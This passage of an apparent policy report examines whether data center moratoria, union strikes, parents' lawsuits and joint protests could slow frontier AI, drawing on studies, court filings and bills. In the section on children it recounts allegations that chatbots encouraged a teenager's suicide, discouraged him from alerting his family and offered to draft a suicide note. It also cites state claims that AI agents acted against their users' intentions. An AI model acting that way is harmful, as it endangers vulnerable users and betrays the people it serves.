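| 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months | Lifland |

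The figures measure slightly different things. Those for waiting periods are delays to the full automation of AI research, and they assume companies apply the rule to each improved model from now on. All of Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Even so, a rule about how companies use their models seems able to slow frontier AI more than a ban covering a twentieth of their computing power, and it would not require anyone to stop building data centers.

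The AI Futures Project also favors capping the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. A company under such a cap would have to hold back its research but could serve as many customers as it liked. A data center moratorium would have nearly the opposite effect, because a company short of data centers can protect its research by limiting service to customers.

Neither Amodei's delay nor his proposed waiting period is a pause in frontier AI development. Amodei wrote that pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland disagrees and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, then use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

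### What could make the effect larger

Small delays from separate bans could add up to a long one. In the formula above, removing 5% of capacity causes a 20-day delay, but removing 50% causes a delay of about nine months, nearly 14 times as long for ten times the share. Companies would also find it harder to relocate projects as more places reject them. Fortune (2026) argues that a thousand local objections, each reasonable, together become "a national constraint on infrastructure". Losing half of all capacity would be extraordinary, though. At 2.5-fold growth, it would mean stopping five-sixths of the capacity companies planned to add in a year.

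Local opposition to data centers came too late to slow frontier AI in 2027. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, found that in the 20 states with the most planned capacity, roughly three-quarters of the capacity due that year was already under construction. They are less sure about 2028. They expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, most of which developers have not started building, and they regard a prolonged permit freeze in Texas as the biggest single risk. There were 173 new local moratoria in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025, according to a chart in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026).

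States may settle for setting conditions on data centers instead of banning them. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has offered developers faster permits and tax incentives if they meet state standards, although 74% of the state's voters oppose an AI data center in their community, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Similar offers from other governors could calm the opposition while speeding up some construction.

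A national ban would be different, and Masley names it as the main way he could be wrong. He thinks a national moratorium, combined with export controls strict enough to stop China from catching up, might be good policy. Opponents of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill also expect it to have a large effect. Koopman and Frazier (2026) write in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers* that "pausing data centers is pausing AI". The formula partly supports this claim. If nobody added computing capacity for a year, the industry would reach each later level of capacity one year late. AI progress would be delayed by less than a year, since researchers would look for ways to get more out of the computers they had.

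Bans could also frighten investors into funding fewer data centers everywhere. Oracle has taken steps to protect itself from the cost of delays to Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico that has run into local opposition, permitting trouble and a shortage of power. Fortune cites an Axios report that AI executives were in "full panic mode" over the politics, but their companies' spending does not look like panic. Davis and Olson report that developers have signed $1 trillion in leases to support the expansion, and Masley observes that the companies spend little of their revenue on fighting the backlash. Attitudes could still have changed since the November elections. *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), written after the elections, described construction from 2028 onward as "up in the air".

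Pause campaigners might value a moratorium as a precedent even if it delayed nothing. A Congress that had once told AI companies to stop building until they met public conditions might find it easier to tell them to stop training. The bill would also give the energy secretary powers of subpoena and inspection similar to those a government would need to enforce a frontier pause. But the inspectors would check water, energy, noise and wages, and would have no duty to find out what a company was training. Masley also sees a danger in the precedent, because voters will treat a moratorium as the tough position on AI and lose interest in regulating the models.

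Moratoria could even make training harder to monitor. Frontier training currently requires a few enormous campuses, which outsiders can find by the heat they give off. A ban that applies only above 20 or 50 megawatts gives developers a reason to spread their computers over many smaller sites. Masley thinks this would make it harder to know where companies are training frontier models.

### Whether construction would move abroad

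Critics of New York's order worry that developers will leave the country. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, warns against pushing investment overseas, and the R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* calls the order a setback in competition with China. This is a weak objection to a single state's moratorium, because a developer turned away from New York can go to Pennsylvania or Ohio instead of moving abroad.

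The possibility that developers would build abroad is a stronger objection to a national ban. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the two most competitive countries for data centers, largely because developers can build quickly there. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The ranking shows where developers would want to build, but not how much power and equipment those countries could supply at short notice.

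Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill also addresses the relocation of data centers abroad. It would require the commerce secretary to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill would establish in the United States. Few countries, if any, have laws that require approval of AI products, share AI's profits with the public and let communities reject data centers, so the prohibition would probably cover most of the world, including American allies. It would make relocation much harder, though countries could still use chips they make themselves.

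State and local moratoria have no such provision. If enough of them passed to push frontier training abroad, the delay would be short, and the companies would train their most capable models where Congress has less power to stop them.

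## Job loss and organized labor

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and people mention job losses more readily than any other harm. Workers have gone on strike partly over AI, and striking requires far more of them than signing a petition or attending a zoning meeting. But the strikers have wanted rules on how their own employers use the technology, and very few have asked AI companies to stop building more capable models.

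This is surprising, because jobs are more closely tied to frontier AI than noise or power bills are. A more capable model can usually do more of people's work, so a frontier pause would protect some jobs that later models might otherwise automate. A worker who fears replacement has a reason to want a pause even if she never thinks about extinction.

### What the Hollywood writers won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, began a 148-day strike in May 2023. AI was one of many issues, along with pay, staffing and streaming. According to WGA's *What We Won*, the union first demanded that studios not use AI to write or rewrite scripts or treat its output as source material, and that nobody train AI on members' work. The studios rejected these demands and offered annual meetings to discuss technology.

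The demand about source material concerned credit and money. A writer who adapts somebody else's story usually has a weaker claim to both than one who invents it. A studio could have generated a rough story with ChatGPT, called it the source and hired a writer to "adapt" it on worse terms. The final contract prevents this by not counting AI text as source material. According to the WGA, studios must also tell writers when material they hand over came from AI, and cannot require writers to use AI software. Writers may choose to use it if the studio agrees.

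The union did not win its demand on training, but it kept the right to argue that existing agreements or laws already prohibit studios from exploiting scripts to train AI. The training demand came closer than the writers' other demands to restricting how developers build AI. Even so, winning it in full would have kept some scripts from developers without limiting how capable their models could become.

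Negotiations in 2026 were much calmer. Fortune (2026) reported that writers and studios reached a deal within weeks. The new contract keeps the 2023 terms and requires studios to notify the union in writing if they license scripts for AI training, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. Three years earlier, the union had tried to forbid such training. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456. WGA (2026) listed new money for the health fund first among the gains and mentioned AI only as a trend to monitor.

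Actors approved their own four-year contract in June 2026, with what their union called protections against synthetic performers. More than 90% of voters supported it, but only about 19% of those eligible voted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). People in Hollywood still worried about AI, but they had a regular way to deal with it that no longer required a strike.

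A contract binds only the companies that sign it. The studios could promise not to treat AI text as source material, but they could not have granted the writers a pause in frontier AI development, because they had no power to stop OpenAI from training models. American labor law also steers unions toward their own workplaces. It requires employers to bargain over pay and working conditions, and it generally forbids unions to strike against one company to put pressure on another.

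Most workers don't have even this limited power. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and in private companies the share is about 6%. A freelance copywriter who loses clients to a chatbot has no union contract to renegotiate and no employer to strike against.

### Dockworkers and nurses

Dockworkers came closer to rejecting a technology outright. In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Their union opposed any automation, full or partial, that replaced its members' jobs. The strike ended with an agreement to raise pay by 62% over six years, and the two sides left automation for later talks. The contract that members ratified in February 2025 bans fully automated terminals but lets employers introduce some partly automated equipment in return for guaranteed jobs.

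The dockworkers could demand so much because ships cannot unload without them and much of the cargo has nowhere else to go. Their success is therefore a poor guide to what office workers could achieve. It was also limited to the ports, since the union had no reason to care whether a factory kept making automated cranes for other customers.

Donald Trump publicly sided with the dockworkers against automation in December 2024, shortly before returning to the presidency. He has since defended the data center industry, which suggests that a politician can oppose automation in one workplace and still promote AI elsewhere.

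Nurses have made a broader argument. National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, held protests in January 2025 that called for safe staffing and safeguards on AI. Its members object to software that estimates how much care a patient needs, because hospitals can use the estimates to overrule bedside nurses or put fewer nurses on a ward. In January 2026, nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at private hospitals in New York City. Their demands included limits on AI as well as staffing, health benefits and protection from violence. As in Hollywood, it is unclear from the size of the strike how many people would have walked out over AI alone.

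National Nurses United invokes the precautionary principle to argue that hospitals should have to show a tool is safe before using it on patients. PauseAI wants developers to meet a similar burden of proof before they train more powerful systems. This similarity may help explain why the union became a partner in October's "Freeze AI Now" walkout, whose aims went well beyond hospital software. Nurses can also present their case as a defense of patients, which is harder for hospitals to dismiss as self-interest. But a union can be listed as a partner without many of its members wanting AI development to stop.

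### Why construction unions want data centers

The AI boom has meant more work for construction unions. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of unions for electricians, pipefitters, ironworkers and other trades, supports building data centers, as the union members at the Marana hearing did. Estimates for Project Blue's first phase imply nearly 17 construction jobs for every permanent one. Construction workers expect every job to end, so they are less troubled than other people that the work is temporary, but they need another project to go to afterward.

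A moratorium would take away that next project, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would also halt work already under way. The bill promises union jobs at later data centers, but an electrician sent home from a half-finished building would have to wait for Congress to pass several other laws.

The building trades and National Nurses United both belong to the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, which makes it hard for the federation to take a side on construction. In October 2025, the federation launched a campaign for rules on AI at work, including a say for employees in how companies introduce it. Electricians and nurses can both support such rules without either group giving anything up for the other.

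Pause campaigners may have made this division harder to overcome by allying with opponents of data centers. A pause on frontier AI development would let companies keep building data centers for inference, so it should eliminate fewer construction jobs than a data center moratorium would. Some jobs could still be lost, because developers might cancel some of the largest campuses if they could not train new models there. The Clamshell Alliance faced a similar problem with nuclear workers and called for retraining and union-level wages.

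### What has happened to employment

AI's effect on jobs so far appears to be concentrated among young workers, which makes it less visible. More people might protest if AI were plainly putting millions out of work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. It finds no sign of widespread job losses across the economy, but a large employment gap between these groups among workers aged 22 to 25.

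Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their numbers had grown as fast as those in less exposed jobs. Total youth employment fell by about 2% in these records, though the 19% gap is easily mistaken for the total fall. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

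The gap has grown from 15% in July 2025, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology companies or account for higher interest rates. It appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to get help with them. In a sample of firms with records going back to 2018, employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. But accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts that difference to about nine points. Adding interest rates and remote work cuts it to eight, which could be due to chance.

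This does not settle whether AI is responsible. Graduates may be struggling for other reasons, or AI may be affecting them in particular because it has learned the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of that paper with a 16% figure, argue that blaming AI is a mistake.

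French data follow a similar pattern. By March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28% in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. However, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

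The evidence that AI causes job loss is weaker in Canada. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported on a Statistics Canada study that found little evidence that AI caused the decline. An earlier study from the same agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. The three countries' results may still be consistent, since a decline confined to young people in certain occupations can easily be missed in a national total.

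### A job that was never advertised

In the United States, France and Canada, young people have had trouble getting hired, but employers have not been dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young American workers in jobs exposed to AI were leaving or losing them less often than before. In France, 23% fewer permanent contracts ended in the most exposed occupations, compared with 6% fewer in the least exposed. Bank of Canada researchers traced the higher risk of unemployment in exposed occupations to difficulty finding work. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in their unemployment to weak hiring.

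Suppose a company has 100 junior employees, 30 of whom leave each year, and 600 people apply to replace them. One year it uses AI for some of the work and hires only 20. Its junior staff falls to 90 without any dismissals. It rejects 580 applicants instead of 570, so ten people miss out on a job because of AI. None of the 580 can know whether they are among the ten. Each would probably have been rejected anyway, and they may all conclude that they need a better résumé.

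These applicants have been harmed, but they don't yet have a grievance, because they cannot say who is responsible or whether anybody treated them unfairly. They also don't know one another. When a factory closes, its workers know the date, the owner and several hundred others in the same position, and they may already have a union. People who were never hired have none of this, and the employees who might speak for them still have their jobs. In a labor market like this, it is easier to understand why participants in American focus groups tended to treat a threatened job as a private matter.

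The French Treasury (DG Trésor) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies that have other causes. A chief executive may prefer announcing an investment in AI to admitting that orders are down. If people believe AI caused the dismissals, they could protest against it even where it played little part.

Mass protest could begin quickly if employers moved from hiring fewer people to dismissing them. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, predicted a "real populist backlash" if unemployment rose by two percentage points and people blamed AI, Axios reported. That increase would leave more than three million more people in the United States out of work. But research on earlier automation suggests that people may not blame the technology even when it has harmed them.

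### Who gained votes from earlier automation

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 were more likely to support radical-right parties if they were more exposed to robots. It estimated each person's exposure from the kind of job they would probably have held before robots spread and from how quickly industries adopted robots. It did not use people's current jobs because robots may already have pushed them into different ones.

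In *Political machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen found that Trump did better in 2016 in parts of the United States where employers had installed more robots. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if the use of robots had not grown in the years before the election. But because Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, many other small influences could also have changed the result.

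Trump and Europe's radical-right parties campaigned mainly against immigration, and Trump also attacked foreign trade, but none of them had promised to ban robots. In *Misattributed blame?*, Wu (2022) argues that people tend to blame foreigners for losses that machines helped cause. Using a national survey, she found that American workers whose jobs were at greater risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favor restrictions on immigration.

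Telling people about automation may not change this. In *No Rage Against the Machines*, Zhang used three survey experiments to inform American workers about automation's effect on jobs. The information convinced them that automation was a threat, but it did not change their views on immigration, trade or welfare. That is discouraging for campaigners who hope to redirect economic anger by explaining its real cause. However, Zhang did not ask about stopping AI development, so it is unknown whether the information could have increased support for that.

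AI may turn out differently. Few voters could name a company that made industrial robots, whereas AI has well-known products and executives who have predicted mass unemployment. The people most exposed to AI are also more likely to have worked in offices than in factories. According to Axios, both Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Bernie Sanders have attacked AI as a threat to working people, so voters on the right and left are already hearing the technology blamed. Politicians who won votes with that message would still have to choose a policy, and stopping frontier training is only one of many they could offer.

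### Demands that follow from job loss

Most of the usual remedies for job loss assume that companies will keep developing AI:

| Demand | What it would do for workers | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Help them move to other occupations | None |
| A tax on automation or AI profits | Pay for benefits, or make replacing people more expensive | Small, if it reduces AI companies' income |
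| Notice of layoffs | Give them time to look for work or negotiate | None |
| Limits on automation | Keep people in particular jobs | Small, if it reduces demand for AI |
| A frontier pause | Prevent further job losses from more capable models | Stops it above a set level |

Notice of layoffs is the most modest of these. American law already requires many large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but this does not help applicants whom a company decides not to hire. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI and positions left unfilled because of it. Such reports could make it much easier to know whom to blame for slow hiring, though they would not slow AI development.

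Limits on automation come closer to what pause campaigners want, because they stop companies from using machines that already work. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, persuaded California's legislature to pass bills requiring a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. If he had signed them, trucking companies would have had less reason to buy the driving software, but its developers could have kept improving it and sold it in other states.

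Taxes could work against a pause. Sanders has proposed a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and other proposals would share AI companies' profits with the public. Once a government relies on that money to pay for pensions or unemployment benefits, halting the industry's growth costs the recipients more.

A frontier pause would also leave much of the problem unsolved. Employers could keep using today's models and finding new tasks for them, so a pause would not bring back a copywriter's lost clients or the entry-level jobs that have disappeared since 2022. Pause campaigners can honestly tell workers that more capable models would probably threaten more jobs, but they would need to combine a pause with one of the other demands to offer anything to people already out of work.

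## Harm to children and the campaigns of parents

Parents who find a chatbot's messages on their dead child's phone know which company to blame, whereas people who miss out on a job because of AI usually cannot tell that AI was the reason. A small number of bereaved families have sued AI companies and testified to Congress, and legislators from both parties have responded with bills to restrict chatbots for children. The families' demands would not restrict the training of frontier models.

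### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them fictional or famous. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google in autumn 2024. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), given to a Senate subcommittee, she called it the first American wrongful death suit against an AI company over a suicide.

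The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets out her allegations. Sewell talked mostly to chatbots imitating *Game of Thrones* characters, which had romantic and sexual conversations with him. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. Shortly before he died, he told a chatbot that he could "come home" to it, and it encouraged him. No court has tested these claims. The judge had to assume they were true when deciding whether the case could proceed.

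The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes and that the app is not a product. Google, which had supplied computing services and later paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal, added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim and let the others continue. She was not ready to call a chatbot's output speech. She also let Garcia treat the app as a product in claims about defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory.

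The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 on confidential terms. No higher court reviewed the ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods of suicide, discouraged him from letting his family see warning signs and offered to draft a suicide note.

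The Raines blame changes to OpenAI's rules. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, they say, OpenAI instructed it to keep such conversations going, and in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing gives their claim some support, but a teenager in growing distress might have used ChatGPT more under the old rules too.

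The Raines also accuse OpenAI of cutting short its safety tests to release the model, GPT-4o, ahead of competitors. Pause campaigners make a similar complaint about the race between AI companies. But the Raines ask for damages and for safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users, and a company could provide both while training its next model.

On the day Adam's family sued, OpenAI promised to improve its safeguards, including by making emergency services easier to reach, as Watwe (2025) reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. But in its court answer that November, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which required minors to have a parent's consent. It also argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

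A California judge grouped the Raines' case with 12 others at the end of January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families and OpenAI still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by proving that a defect in its design caused the harm. Otherwise, they would generally have to prove that OpenAI was careless, which is harder.

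Even large awards would do little to slow OpenAI down. If each of the 33 suits ended in a payment of $50 million (an invented figure), the total would be $1.65 billion. That is about half a percent of the $300 billion at which, according to the Raines, investors valued the company in 2025. Liability could still make developers test models more carefully before release.

### From plaintiffs to campaigners

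When they sued, the Raines said they wanted to "save lives by educating parents and families", according to MLex's *Parents of California teen sue OpenAI, Altman alleging ChatGPT caused suicide* (2025). Three weeks later, Matthew Raine and Garcia testified at the same Senate hearing. Garcia told senators that she had spoken with parents across the country whose children had been groomed or manipulated by chatbots. She also said Character.AI's developer had kept her from reading her son's final messages by claiming they were trade secrets.

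Garcia asked Congress to:

- preserve state laws on product liability and consumer protection;
- ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children;
- require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols;
- give parents access to their children's data;
- prevent companies from using the First Amendment to defend child exploitation;
- keep investigating the industry.

Of her requests, safety testing is the closest to what pause campaigners want. But she asked for testing of AI products, and a company can test whether a product is safe for children without limiting how capable the underlying model is.

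The new campaigners had a lot of help from people who had already fought social media companies. The Social Media Victims Law Center took on some of the suits against OpenAI. In her testimony, Garcia cited a report on Character.AI on the website of ParentsTogether Action, a parents' advocacy group. The campaigners therefore had lawyers, advocates and sympathetic senators to turn to within weeks of the Raines' suit, whereas opponents of the first contested data centers had to find one another.

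Adam's story may also have made people more interested in AI policy. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero from 2021 until the press covered AI-related suicides in late August 2025, and then rose. The open letter calling for a pause and the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park had produced no comparable increase. They used Google Trends, which measures a search's popularity relative to the highest point on the chart, so the figures do not show how many people were searching.

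Other events could explain part of the rise. The day before the Raines sued, 44 state attorneys general had warned AI companies about chatbots that harm children. When the press covered Sewell's death in October 2024, searches for "AI suicide" went up but searches for "AI regulation" did not. A child's death may direct attention to regulation only when officials are already discussing it. Searching for a subject also takes much less commitment than campaigning on it.

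### Limits on chatbots and classrooms

Companies restricted children's access before most lawmakers did. OpenAI introduced parental controls two weeks after the Senate hearing, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. The main measures differ in how much they restrict:

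| Measure | Stage | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Signed October 2025 | Companion chatbots must have a protocol for talk of suicide and remind minors that they are talking to AI |
| New York's S 9051 | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 | No companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation |
| GUARD Act | Introduced in the US Senate in October 2025 | No AI companions for minors, and age checks for chatbot users |
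| SAFE KIDS Act | Introduced in the US Senate in June 2026 | Child safety, privacy and parental controls |
| Kim–Husted bill | Introduced in the US Senate in July 2026 | Parental safeguards, and no romantic interactions with children or encouragement of self-harm |

The title of Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) is premature, because the governor had not yet signed the bill when the article appeared. All three Senate bills have sponsors from both parties. Republican Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing where Garcia spoke, introduced the GUARD Act with Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

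None of these measures limits the training of frontier models. A company can comply by checking ages or changing how a finished model behaves. It might lose some young customers, but most of the revenue from its most capable models comes from adults and businesses.

Congress has moved more slowly on children's online safety than bipartisan support for the issue would suggest. The House passed a package of bills by a wide margin in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, Blumenthal's older bill on harmful design (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The committee approved four proposals that day, some of them covering chatbots. Several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate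 Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The obstacle here was disagreement over how strict the law should be, which pressure from more parents would not necessarily resolve.

Ambrose, writing for the technology think tank ITIF, opposes blanket bans and age verification, which she considers ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Her proposals would interfere with AI development even less than the bans would.

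Some school districts have gone further than most states. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for students of all ages. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework, so a school ban might prevent some children from starting that way. But a district has little control over what teenagers do on their own phones at night, and it has no control over which models OpenAI trains.

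### State lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All but Arizona had Republican attorneys general. Arizona's attorney general, the Democrat Kris Mayes, had also challenged Project Blue's power agreement. The eight states filed separately but used the same lawyers and many identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

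They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite cases in which the chatbot allegedly encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policy.

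OpenAI could address a claim of deception by being more honest about the risks or by making the product match its promises, and neither would require it to stop developing better models.

The attorneys general also made complaints that go beyond harm to children. They accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next without enough testing and of breaking a promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI agents can act against their users' intentions. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Of the legal actions that began with harm to children, this claim comes closest to frontier development, because companies test agents before releasing them. But a court that ruled for Iowa would more likely order safer tests than forbid a training run.

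In these suits, as in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, officials connect present harms with the danger of losing control of AI, but this is not evidence that parents have made the same connection.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove it.

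Several groups wanted that result because each had its own state laws to protect:

| Opponents of the provision | What they stood to lose |
|---|---|
| Child-safety groups and parents | Laws on chatbots and social media |
| Musicians and actors | Laws against AI copies of their voices and faces, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act |
| Governors and state attorneys general | The power to regulate AI, and possibly broadband money |
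| Groups worried about extinction | Safety rules for frontier developers, such as a bill then awaiting the governor's signature in New York |

These groups changed senators' minds less than the margin suggests. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans, and Hawley was already opposed. The decisive senator was probably Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act with Blumenthal and whose state is home to much of the country music industry. On 29 June she agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on people's likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

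She abandoned the deal a day later, saying the provision could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Child-safety advocates and musicians therefore have the best claim to have changed a specific senator's vote. The provision had little chance of surviving after she withdrew her support. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

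State officials probably influenced other Republicans. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had objected to the ban, and the governors' letter made it harder to dismiss opposition as a Democratic cause. The influence of people worried about extinction is harder to trace. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican, came nearest to their argument when she said nobody knew what AI could do in ten years. She threatened to vote against the final bill if the ban stayed in, which mattered because the House had passed the first version by a single vote.

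All these groups could support the demand that Congress not interfere with the states. A parent and a singer could both back it without agreeing on what any state should do next. A frontier pause would need agreement on one particular law, and it would give parents little immediate help because existing chatbots would keep running.

Blackburn's short-lived deal also shows how easily an opponent could have divided the groups. If the deal's wording had satisfied her, child-safety groups and musicians might have kept their laws while rules for frontier developers disappeared. Trump's December 2025 executive order similarly exempted child-safety laws from its proposed federal override.

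### Why parents go to court instead of marching

A lawsuit needs only one injured person and someone to blame, and these families have both. People who fear extinction have no injury to show a judge, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. An attorney general can file a consumer protection suit even if no parents have organized.

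Marches need many people who share a complaint and can gather in one place. Bereaved families are few and live far apart; one of the 33 suits comes from Lebanon. Millions of other parents are worried, but most can respond by changing a setting or taking away a phone.

Parents also depend less on large protests. Protesters march partly to show politicians that ignoring them will lose them votes, but few politicians want to defend chatbots that flirt with children. One mother's testimony can influence a committee more than several thousand strangers outside. So the harm to children has led courts, legislatures and school districts to act, but there is little sign that it has led large numbers of people to join organizations or protest. Messages about children rank high in tests with the public, which may reflect sympathy that campaigners have not yet turned into participation.

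There is also no clear evidence that any parents' organization has endorsed a frontier pause. This does not mean parents oppose one, since few people would ask for a pause in a lawsuit about a particular product. But AI companies can accept many of parents' usual demands. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, announced that they would jointly support a California ballot measure on chatbot safety for children. Garcia compared AI with tobacco, unsafe toys and cars without seat belts. Congress required safety equipment in cars, but this did not stop manufacturers from making faster ones.

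## Joint protests by pause groups and groups fighting present harms

Parents, strikers and data center opponents have mostly asked for things other than a frontier pause. In 2026, several campaigns tried to bring people with different complaints about AI into the same protests. The crowds were small, and the largest of known size was about 300 people. But joint protests test an alliance in a way that polls can't, because each organization has to choose publicly which demands to support. A few groups whose members had joined over water, climate or nursing did call for a halt to AI development.

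### One march in London with two sets of demands

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, which campaigns mainly on present harms, marched together in London in February 2026. PauseAI UK expected the march to be the first protest to unite different kinds of AI campaigners, and the largest so far that was only about AI. Supporters of joint protests hoped that people with other worries would add support for policies both sides wanted.

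The organizers knew that some PauseAI sympathizers might object to a joint protest. People in AI safety tended to like broad coalitions in theory but had misgivings about marching beside groups that did not emphasize extinction risk. PauseAI UK therefore kept its brand distinct from Pull the Plug's, with its own sign-up page and its own demands, which focused on slowing frontier AI development.

Pull the Plug wanted the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. In a citizens' assembly, members of the public chosen by lottery hear evidence from experts, discuss it and make recommendations. Such an assembly could recommend the frontier pause that PauseAI was asking for, or nothing stronger than labels on AI-generated pictures.

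Both groups could march for those demands without contradicting each other, though they differ in urgency. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer profiled in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, believes AI could cause human extinction within two years and has put her astrophysics studies on hold to campaign. Someone who believes this has little time to wait for an assembly to meet, deliberate and report.

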